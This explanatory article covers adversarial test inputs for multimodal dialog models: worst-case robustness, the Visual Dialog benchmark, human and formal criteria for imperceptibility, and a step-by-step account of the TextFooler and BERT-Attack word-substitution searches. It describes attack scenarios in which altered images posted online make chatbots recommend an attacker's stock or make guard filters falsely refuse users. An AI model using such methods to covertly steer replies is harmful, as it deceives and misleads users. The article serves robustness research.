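# Adversarial test inputs for multimodal dialog models that people do not notice

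## What is a worst-case test input for a multimodal dialog model?

A multimodal dialog model is a computer program that answers questions in a conversation containing an image or a sound as well as text. For example, a user can show it a photograph of a street, ask how many people are in it and then ask what they are wearing. Developers usually judge such a model by its average accuracy, the share of ordinary test questions it answers correctly. Average accuracy tells them little about how the model handles changes to an input that should not matter, such as a synonym in the question or a colour shift in the photograph too small for people to see. Such changes can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and an input that does this is called an adversarial test input. A tester who searches for these inputs is testing the model's worst case.

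The idea is older than dialog models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes work from 2004 on spam filters. It also describes how, in 2013, two groups independently discovered an effective optimisation method for producing inputs that a neural network misclassifies. Research still focuses mainly on pictures. Of the 65 studies that Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) tabulated in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, 58 involved images or video and only 9 involved audio.

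### The Visual Dialog task

In *Visual Dialog*, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016) defined the task used in the first known study of how inconspicuous changes of wording affect a dialog model that works with images. To collect conversations, they paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. One worker saw a photograph and its caption and answered questions from the other, who saw only the caption and asked questions to imagine the scene. Each finished conversation has ten questions and answers. The first large release of the dataset, VisDial, contains about 1.23 million question-answer pairs on about 123,000 photographs of everyday scenes.

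Hiding the photograph from the questioner was meant to avoid a bias in an older dataset, VQA. People writing VQA questions could see the picture, and they tended to ask about things that were in it. A program that answered "yes" to every VQA question beginning "Do you see a" reached 87% accuracy without using the image.

A test item in Visual Dialog consists of an image with its caption, the earlier questions and answers, a new question, and 100 candidate answers for the model to rank. One candidate is the answer the human gave. Others are answers to the 50 most similar questions about other photographs, and the 30 most frequent answers in the dataset, such as "yes" and "2". Random answers fill the remaining places. Das and colleagues scored a model by how high it ranked the human answer, and their simplest measure is the share of questions for which that answer comes first. A discriminative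 model can only score the candidates it receives, while a generative model writes answers word by word and, for the test, ranks the candidates by the probability it assigns to each.

The earlier conversation matters because people refer back to it. Das and colleagues found a pronoun in 38% of the questions and in 98% of the conversations.

*Adversarial Textual Robustness of Visual Dialog* (Yu and Rieser, 2023) illustrates a worst-case input with a picture captioned "We are looking out a window onto a street scene." The next question is "Are any of them stores?", and the model correctly ranks "Yes" first. When "stores" is replaced with "retailers", the model ranks "No" first. The picture and the earlier conversation are unchanged, and a person looking at the street would still answer yes.

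### Current models

Recent multimodal dialog models that take images, called vision-language models, write their answers as free text instead of choosing from a list. The image also stays in the context, the material the model processes each time it produces a reply. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) expresses the probability of a given reply at turn i as depending on the image, the current prompt, and every earlier prompt and reply. An altered image is therefore an input to every later reply, and in the paper's experiments it could still change a reply after more than 25 unrelated turns.

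A Visual Dialog test also differs from a live chat in its conversation history, which contains the answers a human gave in the earlier rounds. In a live chat, the history contains the model's own answers, so a mistake in the second turn becomes part of the input to the third.

### A formal definition

Let x stand for the complete input: the image or sound, the conversation so far and the new question. Let F(x) be the model's answer and y the right answer. An altered version x′ is an adversarial test input when

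F(x) = y, F(x′) ≠ y, and the right answer to x′ is still y.

The change may be in any part of x. Jain and colleagues give each part its own alteration and its own size limit, since a limit that suits pixels makes no sense for words. For images, the usual limit is the pixel budget ε, the most that any colour value may change, measured in steps of 1/255 of the full range. For text, it is often a similarity threshold s, the lowest score at which a tester accepts the new sentence as close enough to the old one.

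The condition F(x) = y excludes questions that the model already got wrong. Visual Dialog has many of these: the ten models that Yu and Rieser tested ranked the right answer first for between 42% and 51% of the original questions. The requirement that y remain the right answer after the change matters more. Changing "stores" to "churches" creates a different question, so the model is not necessarily wrong to give a different answer.

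Checking only whether F(x′) ≠ y can mislead when the model ranks candidate answers, because the new top answer may mean nearly the same as the old one. Yu and Rieser counted an attack as successful whenever the top answer was no longer the human one. In one of their cases, it changed from "No pets or people" to "No", which means nearly the same in context. They therefore also used a graded score, based on human ratings of how well each candidate fits. In the street example, "Yes" is rated 0.8, "I think so" 0.2 and "No" zero, so a flip from "Yes" to "No" is a real failure.

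Free-text replies need a further rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. Schlarmann and Hein (2026) searched replies for keywords, such as the name of a company the altered image was meant to promote. Four people checked 56 turns from conversations that the keyword rule had marked as successes, and they agreed with the rule every time. Because the sample included only those conversations, the check doesn't show whether the keywords missed other successful attacks.

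### Worst case, average case and random noise

Suppose a tester fixes the set of altered versions of x that are acceptable, for instance every image within pixel budget ε of the original, with the original included. Three different measurements are then possible:

- Average accuracy is the share of original inputs for which F(x) = y.
- Accuracy under random noise is the average share of correct answers when the tester draws x′ at random from the set.
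- Worst-case accuracy is the share of original inputs for which F(x′) = y for every x′ in the set.

Worst-case accuracy can never exceed accuracy on the original questions or on random rewordings. If a question has a thousand acceptable rewordings and the model fails on one of them, a test that picks one at random will miss the failure 999 times in a thousand, while a worst-case test counts the question as a failure.

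Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, tested OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model, on questions about pictures. Its accuracy on the OK-VQA dataset fell from 34.72% on the original pictures to 1.92% after a search for the most damaging change within a pixel budget of 1, the smallest possible step in colour.

The search caused the damage, since the permitted change was tiny. When OpenFlamingo captioned 100 pictures with the budget still at 1, its caption score was about 74 after one search step, compared with about 84 for unaltered pictures from the same collection. Ten steps lowered the score to 39 and five thousand lowered it to 7.5, not far above the score of about 3 for mismatched human captions. These results are also a reason for caution about the term "worst case", because a search finds only the worst input that its method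 and computing time allow. The 1.92% came from 500 steps, as many as the experimenters could run, so the true worst-case accuracy is at most 1.92% and may be lower.

Searching has a smaller advantage for wording. Yu and Rieser compared replacing a randomly chosen word with replacing the word on which the model's answer depended most. On one model, the share of questions for which the right answer ranked first fell by 7.6% of its original value with the random choice and by 9.6% with the targeted one. The difference is probably small largely because the questions are short and offer few words to choose between. The average VisDial question has 5.1 words according to Das and colleagues and 6.2 according to Yu and Rieser, though Das and colleagues list 6.2 as the average for VQA. The comparison varied only which word was replaced, so it does not measure the effect of random typing errors.

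### Access and aim

How thoroughly a tester can search for a worst-case input depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the tester can use the model's internal parameters to calculate which small change increases the error fastest. Vassilev and colleagues note that this assumes a very well-informed adversary and is mainly done to learn how a system withstands the worst one. With black-box access, which Yu and Rieser used, the tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which may include confidence scores or only the answer. With gray-box access, the tester knows part of the model, such as the component that processes images. A white-box search that finds no failure is much better evidence of robustness than a black-box search that finds none.

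A tester without white-box access to a model usually builds the input on a surrogate, an open model whose parameters are available, and then tries it on the model of interest. Success on the second model is called transfer. Jain and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which images optimised on open image-processing components caused Google's chatbot Bard, whose parameters were not public, to describe them incorrectly. Transfer seems most likely between related models. The images in Schlarmann and Hein's 2026 study, built on the open model Qwen3-VL, worked about as well on two models that other developers had made by training Qwen3-VL further. Transfer to models available only through a company's interface remained an open problem for their method.

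Testers also differ in what they count as success. In an untargeted test, any wrong answer counts, and the search pushes the model's answer as far as possible from the right one. In a targeted test, the tester picks a particular wrong answer and searches for an input that makes it as probable as possible. Targeted tests are harder. In the 2023 captioning experiments, ten steps of untargeted search halved the quality of OpenFlamingo's captions. Ten steps of targeted search produced the chosen caption for none of 100 pictures, and five thousand steps produced it for 83.

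### Why testers look for inputs that nobody notices

The tests described here assume an honest user. Much of the publicity about attacks on chatbots concerns users who try to obtain forbidden content, but those users are the attackers and don't need to hide the input from themselves. An honest user can encounter a worst-case input in two ways.

A worst-case input can arise by accident. In *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog*, an earlier version of their study, Yu and Rieser (2022) point out that some adversarial inputs occur naturally, when a user happens to choose the wrong word or when fog covers a scene. In one failure they found, the model answered "White" to "What color is the plane?" but "Not sure" when the question used the British spelling "colour". A garbled sentence that breaks the model would be much less interesting, because few users would type it. However, a search can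 prove that a harmful wording exists without showing how often people use it. The argument that such inputs occur naturally is also weak for images, since thousands of tiny colour changes that all push the model towards the same error are unlikely to arise by chance.

The main reason to test with images is that third parties can supply them. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) points out that many systems process content their users neither made nor control, and applies the basic security rule that any such content may be hostile. In the scenario of the 2026 study by Schlarmann and Hein, someone alters an attractive photograph within a pixel budget of 8 and posts it online. A user downloads it and asks a chatbot where the place is. The chatbot answers normally, but much later, when the user asks which stock to buy, it recommends the one the attacker chose. *The Boy Who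 Cried Wolf* (2026) describes a different harm, which affects services that run a guard model, a filter that checks each request before the service acts on it. A competitor could alter pictures of pets or landscapes and spread them on image-sharing sites, causing the filter to reject honest customers for violence or sexual content that is not there. Both attacks require the picture to look ordinary to the user, because a visibly damaged one would not spread.

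Yu and Rieser thought black-box attacks on images very unlikely in the real world, because computing them during a conversation would take too much computation. This objection applies less to a third party, who can prepare the picture in advance. They can also try many pictures on a copy of the model and post only those that work, so a modest average success rate in the laboratory may understate the danger.

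Still, these are laboratory demonstrations, and real attacks on other systems seem to be cruder. Vassilev and colleagues report that, of 4,600 examined web pages that were hard for a commercial phishing detector to classify, about 100 were adversarial. Their makers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

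## When does an input count as plausible and undetected?

A cropped or blurred picture can go unnoticed on a phishing page because the visitor has no clean copy to compare it with. The change would be obvious next to the original. Requiring only that the right answer stay the same does not distinguish these two cases. Researchers have proposed several further requirements, and an input can meet one but fail another.

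### Criteria for altered text

An image can change so little that nobody can tell the two versions apart, but two different sentences are never truly indistinguishable. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, therefore proposed four requirements for altered text. It should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the original (measured, for instance, by the number of changed characters) and raise no suspicion that somebody has modified it. They showed how each can fail with a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

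- Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" keeps the grammar and most of the letters but changes the meaning.
- Replacing "compare" with "compares" keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar.
- Spelling "summer's" as "5umm3r's" and padding "compare" with stray characters leaves the line readable, but it no longer overlaps closely with the original.
- "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and is acceptable grammar, but a reader may suspect a change because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

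The failures overlap somewhat, since most readers would also find the misspelled line suspicious. The clearest cases are the "winter's" version, which looks normal but changes the meaning, and the "gonna" version, which looks wrong even though the meaning is the same.

Which requirements apply depends on the task. An edit that preserves the meaning of an input usually leaves the correct answer unchanged, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. If a model must tell Modern from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct answer. Context also affects whether readers become suspicious, since a sentence that is unremarkable in a kindergartner's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

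For visual dialog, Yu and Rieser used three criteria, which they attribute to Morris and colleagues: semantic similarity, grammaticality and label consistency. They describe label consistency as staying unnoticed by people, but they define it as people still giving the correct answer. An input can meet that definition and still look suspicious. The "gonna" line would pass because nobody would misunderstand it. One of their own altered questions, "Is it a close up of their confront or their bodies?", might also pass because a reader can guess that "confront" stands for "faces", but that reader would certainly notice that something was wrong. Yu and Rieser conclude that such attacks mostly remain undetected, but their evidence is that most raters thought the answer had not changed, which supports validity and does not measure detection.

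*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) calls a text valid if people give it the same label as the original, and natural if they believe a person wrote it. A fake news item that mentions "Donald Hobo" may get past an automatic filter, but readers would not take it for real news. The paper also measures detection in two ways. Suspiciousness is the share of altered texts that people call computer-altered, and detectability is the share of altered words that they can point to. These can differ because a reader can be sure that a text is wrong without finding the altered word.

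An input is plausible when it is valid and natural in its context, which in a multimodal dialog includes the picture. Yu and Rieser asked people to rate, from 1 to 4, how close "Is the furnace lit?" is in meaning to "Is the fireplace lit?" The average was 2.33 without the picture and 1.67 with it, because the picture showed a living room. Such cases seem uncommon, since across all questions the picture lowered the average rating only from 3.56 to 3.52.

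### Do real attacks need to be imperceptible?

Much of the research on images starts from a stricter requirement, that people cannot see any difference from the original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers face such a restriction. They sorted attacks into five classes by what the attacker may submit:

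- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker starts from an input that somebody else has picked and may make only changes that a person cannot detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The attacker again starts from a given input but may change it visibly if the content survives. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to evade a copyright filter, because the viewers are on the streamer's side.
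- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may submit anything that looks or sounds real to a person. An example is a voicemail that seems innocent to the people in the room but makes a voice assistant unlock a door.
- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may submit anything that carries a required message or function, such as a spam email that still delivers its advertisement.
- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker may submit anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

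Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example, among real products and services, of an attack that requires the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. They argue that attackers often benefit from a less noticeable change but can succeed without one. They criticised the popular example of a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, because knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. An attacker who needs only any error can also submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong.

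Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, replied with the example of ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. An advertising network wants a particular advertisement to reach the user, so it cannot keep trying new ones until one gets through. It also wants the user not to notice the attack. The network can study the ad blocker's model in advance because the program runs on users' computers.

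Attacks on honest users of multimodal dialog models are a second counterexample, since these users have to accept the altered picture. The 2024 survey *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* distinguishes attacks on users from attacks by users. Schlarmann and Hein limited their 2023 attacks to pixel budgets of 1 and 4, and criticised contemporary work that allowed unlimited changes because honest users would notice them. An attacker who wants a specific reply could not rely on submitting ordinary photographs until the model fails on one, since no ordinary photograph is likely to make it recommend the attacker's website.

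These replies show that some attackers have to avoid notice, but not quite that the altered image must be indistinguishable from the original. Someone who downloads a photograph or sees an advertisement usually has no original to compare it with. A visibly edited picture could work in both cases if the edit looked like the effect of an ordinary filter or a poor camera. Under Gilmer and colleagues' classes, the honest-user attack therefore seems closest to a non-suspicious input. An indistinguishable image is sufficient for this attack but probably not necessary.

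The reply also has to seem normal, because a user who sees nothing wrong with a picture may still become suspicious when the answer makes no sense. The 2024 survey describes an attack whose optimisation balances an imperceptible change, a useful reply and the misuse of a software tool connected to the model.

Testers also have a reason to keep changes small that does not depend on attackers. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on pixel changes lets a tester reuse the original image's correct answer for every image close to it. The tester can then score millions of altered images without asking anybody what they show. The limit is used here to guarantee that the answer is still valid, and people not noticing the change is a by-product.

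### Formal definitions of "undetected"

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, converted Gilmer and colleagues' classes into a definition with a concept from cryptography, the distinguisher. A distinguisher D is any procedure that takes an input x and outputs 1 if it judges x to be adversarial and 0 if it judges x to be benign. Fenaux and Kerschbaum call it human-like if its abilities match those of a person or of a real system that people have made. Let A be the set of adversarial inputs and B the set of benign ones. The inputs are indistinguishable for D when

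|Pr(D(x) = 1 for x from A) − Pr(D(x) = 1 for x from B)| = 0.

This means that D flags inputs from both sets equally often. The flag rate for ordinary inputs is subtracted because observers flag some of those too. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, but also 21.4% of the originals, a gap of about 39 percentage points. In an even mix of altered and original texts, the share of correct judgements is 50% plus half the gap, here about 69%. A gap of zero gives 50%, which is why Morris and colleagues took 50% accuracy as the sign that judges could not tell the texts apart.

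Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider a gap of exactly zero too strict in practice and add a looser condition called stealth. If A and B together contain n inputs, the gap must shrink at least as fast as log(n)/n, up to a constant factor. For a thousand inputs, log(n)/n is about 0.007, and for a million it is about 0.00001. No single experiment can confirm the condition, because it concerns how the gap changes as n grows and doesn't specify the constant. Even measuring a gap of 0.7 percentage points would take tens of thousands of human judgements.

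Both conditions also depend on the choice of distinguisher D. If D never flags anything, its gap is zero for every input, however crude. Two theoretical papers avoid this by considering all defenders below a certain computing capacity. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) calls an attack undetectable if every such defender can tell its queries from random natural ones only slightly better than chance. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) requires that the defenders flag a batch of altered inputs about as often as a natural batch, while answering most of the altered batch incorrectly. However, limits on computing capacity do not correspond to limits on what people see, so these definitions suit automatic filters better than users.

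Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, went further and asked when even the best possible statistical test would fail. They studied programs that control simple simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole, while an attacker falsifies what the program observes. Let P(o) be the probability of a series of observations o without the attack and Q(o) its probability under attack. They measured detectability with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

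KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(o) log(P(o)/Q(o)),

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. At zero, no test can do better than guessing. Their attacker causes as much damage as possible while keeping the divergence below a chosen limit.

A small example from the paper shows how much damage an attacker gives up to stay undetected. A system starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the program must choose the action that suits the state. An unrestricted attacker always reports the wrong state, which lowers the program's average reward from 1 to 0. But the program now observes state 1 two thirds of the time, and a statistical test will eventually reveal the change. An undetectable attacker lies every time in state 1 and half the time in state 2. The program then observes state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as it would without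 an attack. Its average reward is 1/6, so the attacker gives up only a sixth of the damage.

In Franzmeyer and colleagues' example, each observation is natural, and only the frequencies can expose the attack. The same could happen with dialog models. British spellings such as "colour" made up about a third of the successful changes in Yu and Rieser's study. No user would object to one of them, but a designer reading thousands of questions might notice that they appear too often. Proving that the divergence is zero would be much harder for dialog models than in Franzmeyer and colleagues' example, because nobody knows the full probability distribution of the questions and photographs that people submit.

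### What a claim of "undetected" must state

Human studies of altered inputs differ so much in their set-up that their detection rates are not directly comparable. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), for example, tested images with large changes in colour or texture. The table compares it with three other studies.

| Study | Who looked | Did they see the original? | What were they asked? | How common were altered inputs? |
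|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Human judges | No | Is this text real or computer-altered? | Shuffled with real texts |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 378 adults | No | Is this text written by a human or computer-altered? | 5 of every 10 texts |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | 10 people unfamiliar with such attacks | They first watched a normal video of the system | Is this the same system as in the first video? | Shuffled with normal videos |
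| *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* | Online crowd workers | Yes, both images together for three seconds | Which image is realistic? | One in every pair |

The observer has to be specified because a user, a paid annotator, the system's designer and an automatic filter detect different things. For example, the designer may have logs of many conversations, while the user sees one. Users can also differ considerably from one another. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, people's success at spotting altered text varied with their command of English.

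Access to the original can make detection much easier. A person who sees only "Is the furnace lit?" has little reason to suspect a change, but the changed word is obvious next to the original question. Viewing time matters too. The crowd workers could barely pick out the recoloured and retextured images after a three-second look, but they might notice the changes if they had longer to look at a picture on their own screen. Gilmer and colleagues also argue that detection depends on the observer's time and motivation to find differences.

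Warnings change what people look for. Dyrmishi and colleagues told participants at the start of their questionnaire that a program had replaced words in some texts, while Franzmeyer and colleagues worded their question so that participants would not think of attacks. Ordinary chatbot users get no warning, so a study that warns its participants probably overstates how often users would notice altered inputs.

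The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common altered inputs are. If Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants flagged texts at the same rates in a collection of 1,000 texts of which only 10 were altered, they would flag about 6 of the altered texts and about 212 of the 990 originals, so fewer than 3% of their alarms would be correct. If half the texts were altered, about 74% would be correct. The same problem affects automatic detectors. Franzmeyer and colleagues set theirs to raise false alarms on 3% of unaltered inputs. Even if such a detector caught all 10 altered texts, it would also flag about 30 originals, so three in four alarms would be false. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* also requires a defence to let natural inputs through, because a filter that rejected everything would miss no altered inputs.

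### Automatic stand-ins for human judgement

A search for adversarial test inputs may check thousands of candidates, too many to show to people, so testers use automatic measures. Fenaux and Kerschbaum treat these measures as approximations of a human-like distinguisher.

For text, the usual measure is the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. A neural network, often the Universal Sentence Encoder, converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the score for two lists u and v is

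cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The tester accepts the altered sentence if the score is at least the similarity threshold s. Morris and colleagues report that the encoder's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on a standard benchmark, so many individual scores could still be wrong. At a threshold of 0.7, the strictest Yu and Rieser tried, one of their examples changed "Is her hair pulled back?" to "Is her wig pulled back?". The score is calculated without the picture, so it could not reflect that a furnace is out of place in a living room. The right threshold is also uncertain. Yu and Rieser normally used 0.5, whereas Morris and colleagues needed 0.98 before people agreed that altered reviews kept their meaning. A threshold of 0.98 may not suit questions of five or six words, because replacing one word changes a large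 part of the sentence.

Grammar is a separate requirement, which several of these studies check with LanguageTool, a free program that applies thousands of handwritten rules and uses statistics to find unusual word sequences. It can catch "a grates, lanky flick", one of the altered film reviews that Morris and colleagues collected. Another review in their collection changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which sounds wrong but breaks no rule of grammar. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that LanguageTool reported errors in 17.7% of altered texts, while people who saw both the original and altered versions thought the alteration had introduced errors in 40.6%. As more words changed, LanguageTool found more errors but people reported fewer.

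For images, testers mostly use pixel norms. If δᵢ is the change in colour value i, the p-norm of the whole change is

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, it approaches the largest single change, which the pixel budget ε limits. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a sufficiently small change of this kind is invisible. But the measure and human vision soon diverge. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet it changes most colour values and so produces a large norm. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that removing a few important edges can greatly alter what people see while producing only a small norm. According to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), closeness in pixel norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look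 alike.

Pixel norms seem to owe much of their popularity to habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used them, half of these because earlier papers had. Its own behavioural study concluded that neither pixel norms nor several alternatives fit human perception. One of those alternatives was structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) also rejected pixel norms after an experiment with human ratings, but considered image-quality measures a good substitute. The two conclusions are partly compatible, because a measure can be better than a pixel norm and still fit perception poorly.

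A newer option is a learned perceptual distance. The best known, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), runs both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal responses, weighted to match people's judgements of similarity. In the human study in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which covered seven kinds of attack, LPIPS distance correlated well with how easily people noticed the changes. But because LPIPS is a neural network, a search can fool it too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found imperceptible changes that often reversed which of two images such a measure rated closer to a third, while people's judgements stayed the same. A measure that correlates well with human judgement on average can therefore still be wrong about an image optimised against it.

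Cosine similarity, pixel norms and LPIPS all measure how far an input is from its original. An honest user doesn't have the original and judges whether the input looks ordinary by itself. A heavily recoloured photograph can look normal despite being far from its original, while a faint regular pattern across a clear sky can attract attention even though it changes the image very little.

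## How are small changes of wording found that make the model fail?

A similarity threshold can accept or reject a new wording, but the tester first has to find one that makes the model fail. This is harder for text than for images. A tester can gradually shift a picture's colours in whichever direction increases the model's error, but there is no word halfway between "stores" and "retailers". Testers usually try many replacement words and watch how the model's scores change.

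Yu and Rieser applied two methods of this kind to visual dialog: TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), and BERT-Attack, from *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020). Both papers tested text-only models, for example on deciding whether a film review is positive. Both methods are black-box and rely on the scores the model gives its answers.

### One question, step by step

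The street-scene question "Are any of them stores?" shows how the search works. The question, the successful replacement and the two answers come from Yu and Rieser, but the scores and the other replacements are made up for illustration.

The tester first looks for the word on which the answer depends most, by deleting one word at a time. Let F_y(x) be the score that the model gives the right answer y for the question x, and let x∖w be the question without the word w. The importance of w is

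I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x∖w).

Suppose "Yes" scores 0.60 for the full question. Without "any" it scores 0.58, so the importance of "any" is 0.02. Without "stores" it scores 0.35, so the importance of "stores" is 0.25, the highest of the five words. If deleting a word changes the top answer, TextFooler also adds the increase in the new top answer's score to the word's importance. The original BERT-Attack replaces each word with a mask instead of deleting it, but Yu and Rieser describe deletion for both methods.

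Next, the tester removes stop words from the ranking. These are common words such as "are", "any", "of" and "them", so only "stores" remains. Yu and Rieser excluded them because replacing question words, prepositions or pronouns made the sentences very ungrammatical. Excluding them probably also helps keep the right answer the same, since their list includes "not", "behind" and "under", and replacing any of these could change what the question asks.

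The tester then collects possible replacements for "stores", say "shops", "retailers", "keeps" and "supplies", and filters them:

- The antonym filter removes words that a dictionary lists as opposites. None of these four is an opposite of "stores".
- The part-of-speech filter removes "keeps", because it is a verb and "stores" is a noun here.
- The similarity filter compares each complete new question with the original and removes those that score below the threshold s, normally 0.5. If "Are any of them supplies?" scores 0.4, it drops out.

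Finally, the tester submits the remaining questions to the model. With "shops", the score of "Yes" falls to 0.50, but "Yes" still ranks first. With "retailers", "No" ranks first and the search ends. When several replacements change the answer, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the question most similar to the original. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the score of the original answer most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. The ranking for this question has no more words, so the search would have failed if "retailers" had not changed the answer.

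The filters can miss changes in meaning. In one example from Yu and Rieser's comparison of filter settings, "Are they indoors?" became "Are they outdoors?" This reverses the right answer, so a model that changed its answer would be correct, but the search would count the attack as a success.

A failed TextFooler search is also weak evidence that no harmful wording exists, because TextFooler replaces one word at a time and never revises an earlier replacement. Morris and colleagues compared it with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most promising altered sentences. Under the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often. The order of replacement matters less for a question with only one or two words to replace.

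### Where the replacements come from

The two methods differ mainly in how they propose replacements. TextFooler uses static word embeddings, a fixed table that assigns each word one list of numbers. The table it uses is designed to place synonyms close together. For each word, TextFooler proposes up to 50 neighbours whose cosine similarity with that word is above 0.7.

Because the table has only one list of numbers per word, it does not separate a word's different meanings. TextFooler changed "Is it a flat screen?" to "Is it a loft screen?" because "flat" can also mean an apartment. It also produced the "confront" question quoted earlier, because "face" as a verb can mean "confront". The part-of-speech filter should have removed both replacements, since "loft" is a noun and "confront" is a verb, but Yu and Rieser report that the tagging program missed them. It may have missed "loft screen"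 because English often puts one noun before another, as in "computer screen".

BERT-Attack takes its replacements from BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. BERT is given the complete question and lists the most probable words at each position. Li and colleagues leave the original word visible because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Since BERT predicts what fits a position, it can produce an opposite as readily as a synonym, so the method needs an antonym filter.

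For the question about faces and bodies, BERT-Attack replaced "faces" with "face", which is ungrammatical there but much closer in meaning than "confront". It found no successful replacement for "flat screen". But it uses only words as context, so it could still propose "furnace" for a fireplace in a living room.

"Synonym substitution" is a somewhat misleading name for these methods. Yu and Rieser sorted the successful BERT-Attack changes by hand, and only 34.3% were synonyms or near-synonyms. About as many switched between British and American spelling. Another 19.7% switched between singular and plural, which can change the answer. For example, if the picture shows more than one dog, "Is the dog a Cocker Spaniel?" may have a different answer from the same question about "dogs".

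### Results for visual dialog

The table gives the results for MCA-I-H, a model that processes the image and the conversation history separately and then combines them. Yu and Rieser used this model for most of their detailed tests.

| | Original questions | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answer ranked first | 50.0% | 43.1% | 45.2% |
| Human answer among the first five | 81.4% | 71.2% | 69.5% |
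| Graded score | 59.6 | 53.7 | 54.6 |
| Queries per question | – | 19.8 | 5.2 |

TextFooler was better at displacing the top answer, reducing top-1 accuracy by 13.8% of its original value, compared with 9.6% for BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack more often pushed the human answer out of the top five. It also needed only about a quarter as many queries, which makes it more efficient and, Yu and Rieser argue, harder to detect. The query counts may leave out some deletion tests, because five queries are too few to delete each word of a six-word question in turn and then try replacements.

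TextFooler's larger effect doesn't prove that it finds more genuine failures. When it changes "flat screen" to "loft screen", the model is answering a different and rather strange question. The automatic similarity score averaged about 0.75 for both methods, so it doesn't show any difference in quality. Morris and colleagues found a similar problem in earlier comparisons, where TextFooler appeared to beat the genetic algorithm because it applied looser constraints.

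The size of the effect is also slightly uncertain. Yu and Rieser count 198 successful BERT-Attack changes among 2,064 questions (9.6%), but a fall in accuracy from 50.0% to 45.2% would correspond to only about 99 questions. They don't explain the difference.

### Why dialog questions are hard to attack

The questions average 6.2 words, so a single replacement changes about 17% of the text. Many questions have almost no words that can be replaced. In "Is it sunny?", only "sunny" is not a stop word, and replacing it changes a third of the question. Long texts give the search far more words to choose from. In Jin and colleagues' tests on film reviews, which averaged 215 words, TextFooler lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing only 6.1% of the words.

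Length can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also report that TextFooler lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0% on a task in which a model decides whether a short statement follows from a description of a scene. The statements average eight words, not many more than the dialog questions. The altered statements had an average similarity score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5 that Yu and Rieser normally required, so looser filtering probably accounts for part of the difference. The dialog model may also recover lost information from the caption and the earlier conversation.

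The stop-word list probably also helps explain why targeting the most important word gained so little over choosing one at random. With stop words excluded, a random choice will often land on the same word. The benefit was somewhat larger on the graded score, which fell by 6.0% with random words and 8.4% with important ones.

The list of candidate answers can make the attack look stronger than it is. "Yes", "yep" and "yeah" are separate candidates, so a switch between them counts as a success, as does the change from "No pets or people" to "No". These harmless changes cannot explain the whole effect, because the graded score also fell.

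Single-word replacement is still used. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), which targets models that match pictures with text, replaces only one word because the texts are short. It tries every listed synonym for every word on a surrogate model and keeps the wording whose embedding has the lowest cosine similarity with that of the picture. A text that no longer matches its picture according to the surrogate is likely to make the tested model fail too. Unlike TextFooler and BERT-Attack, *HQA-VLAttack* can therefore choose the wording without querying the tested model.

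### Paraphrase rules and rewritten sentences

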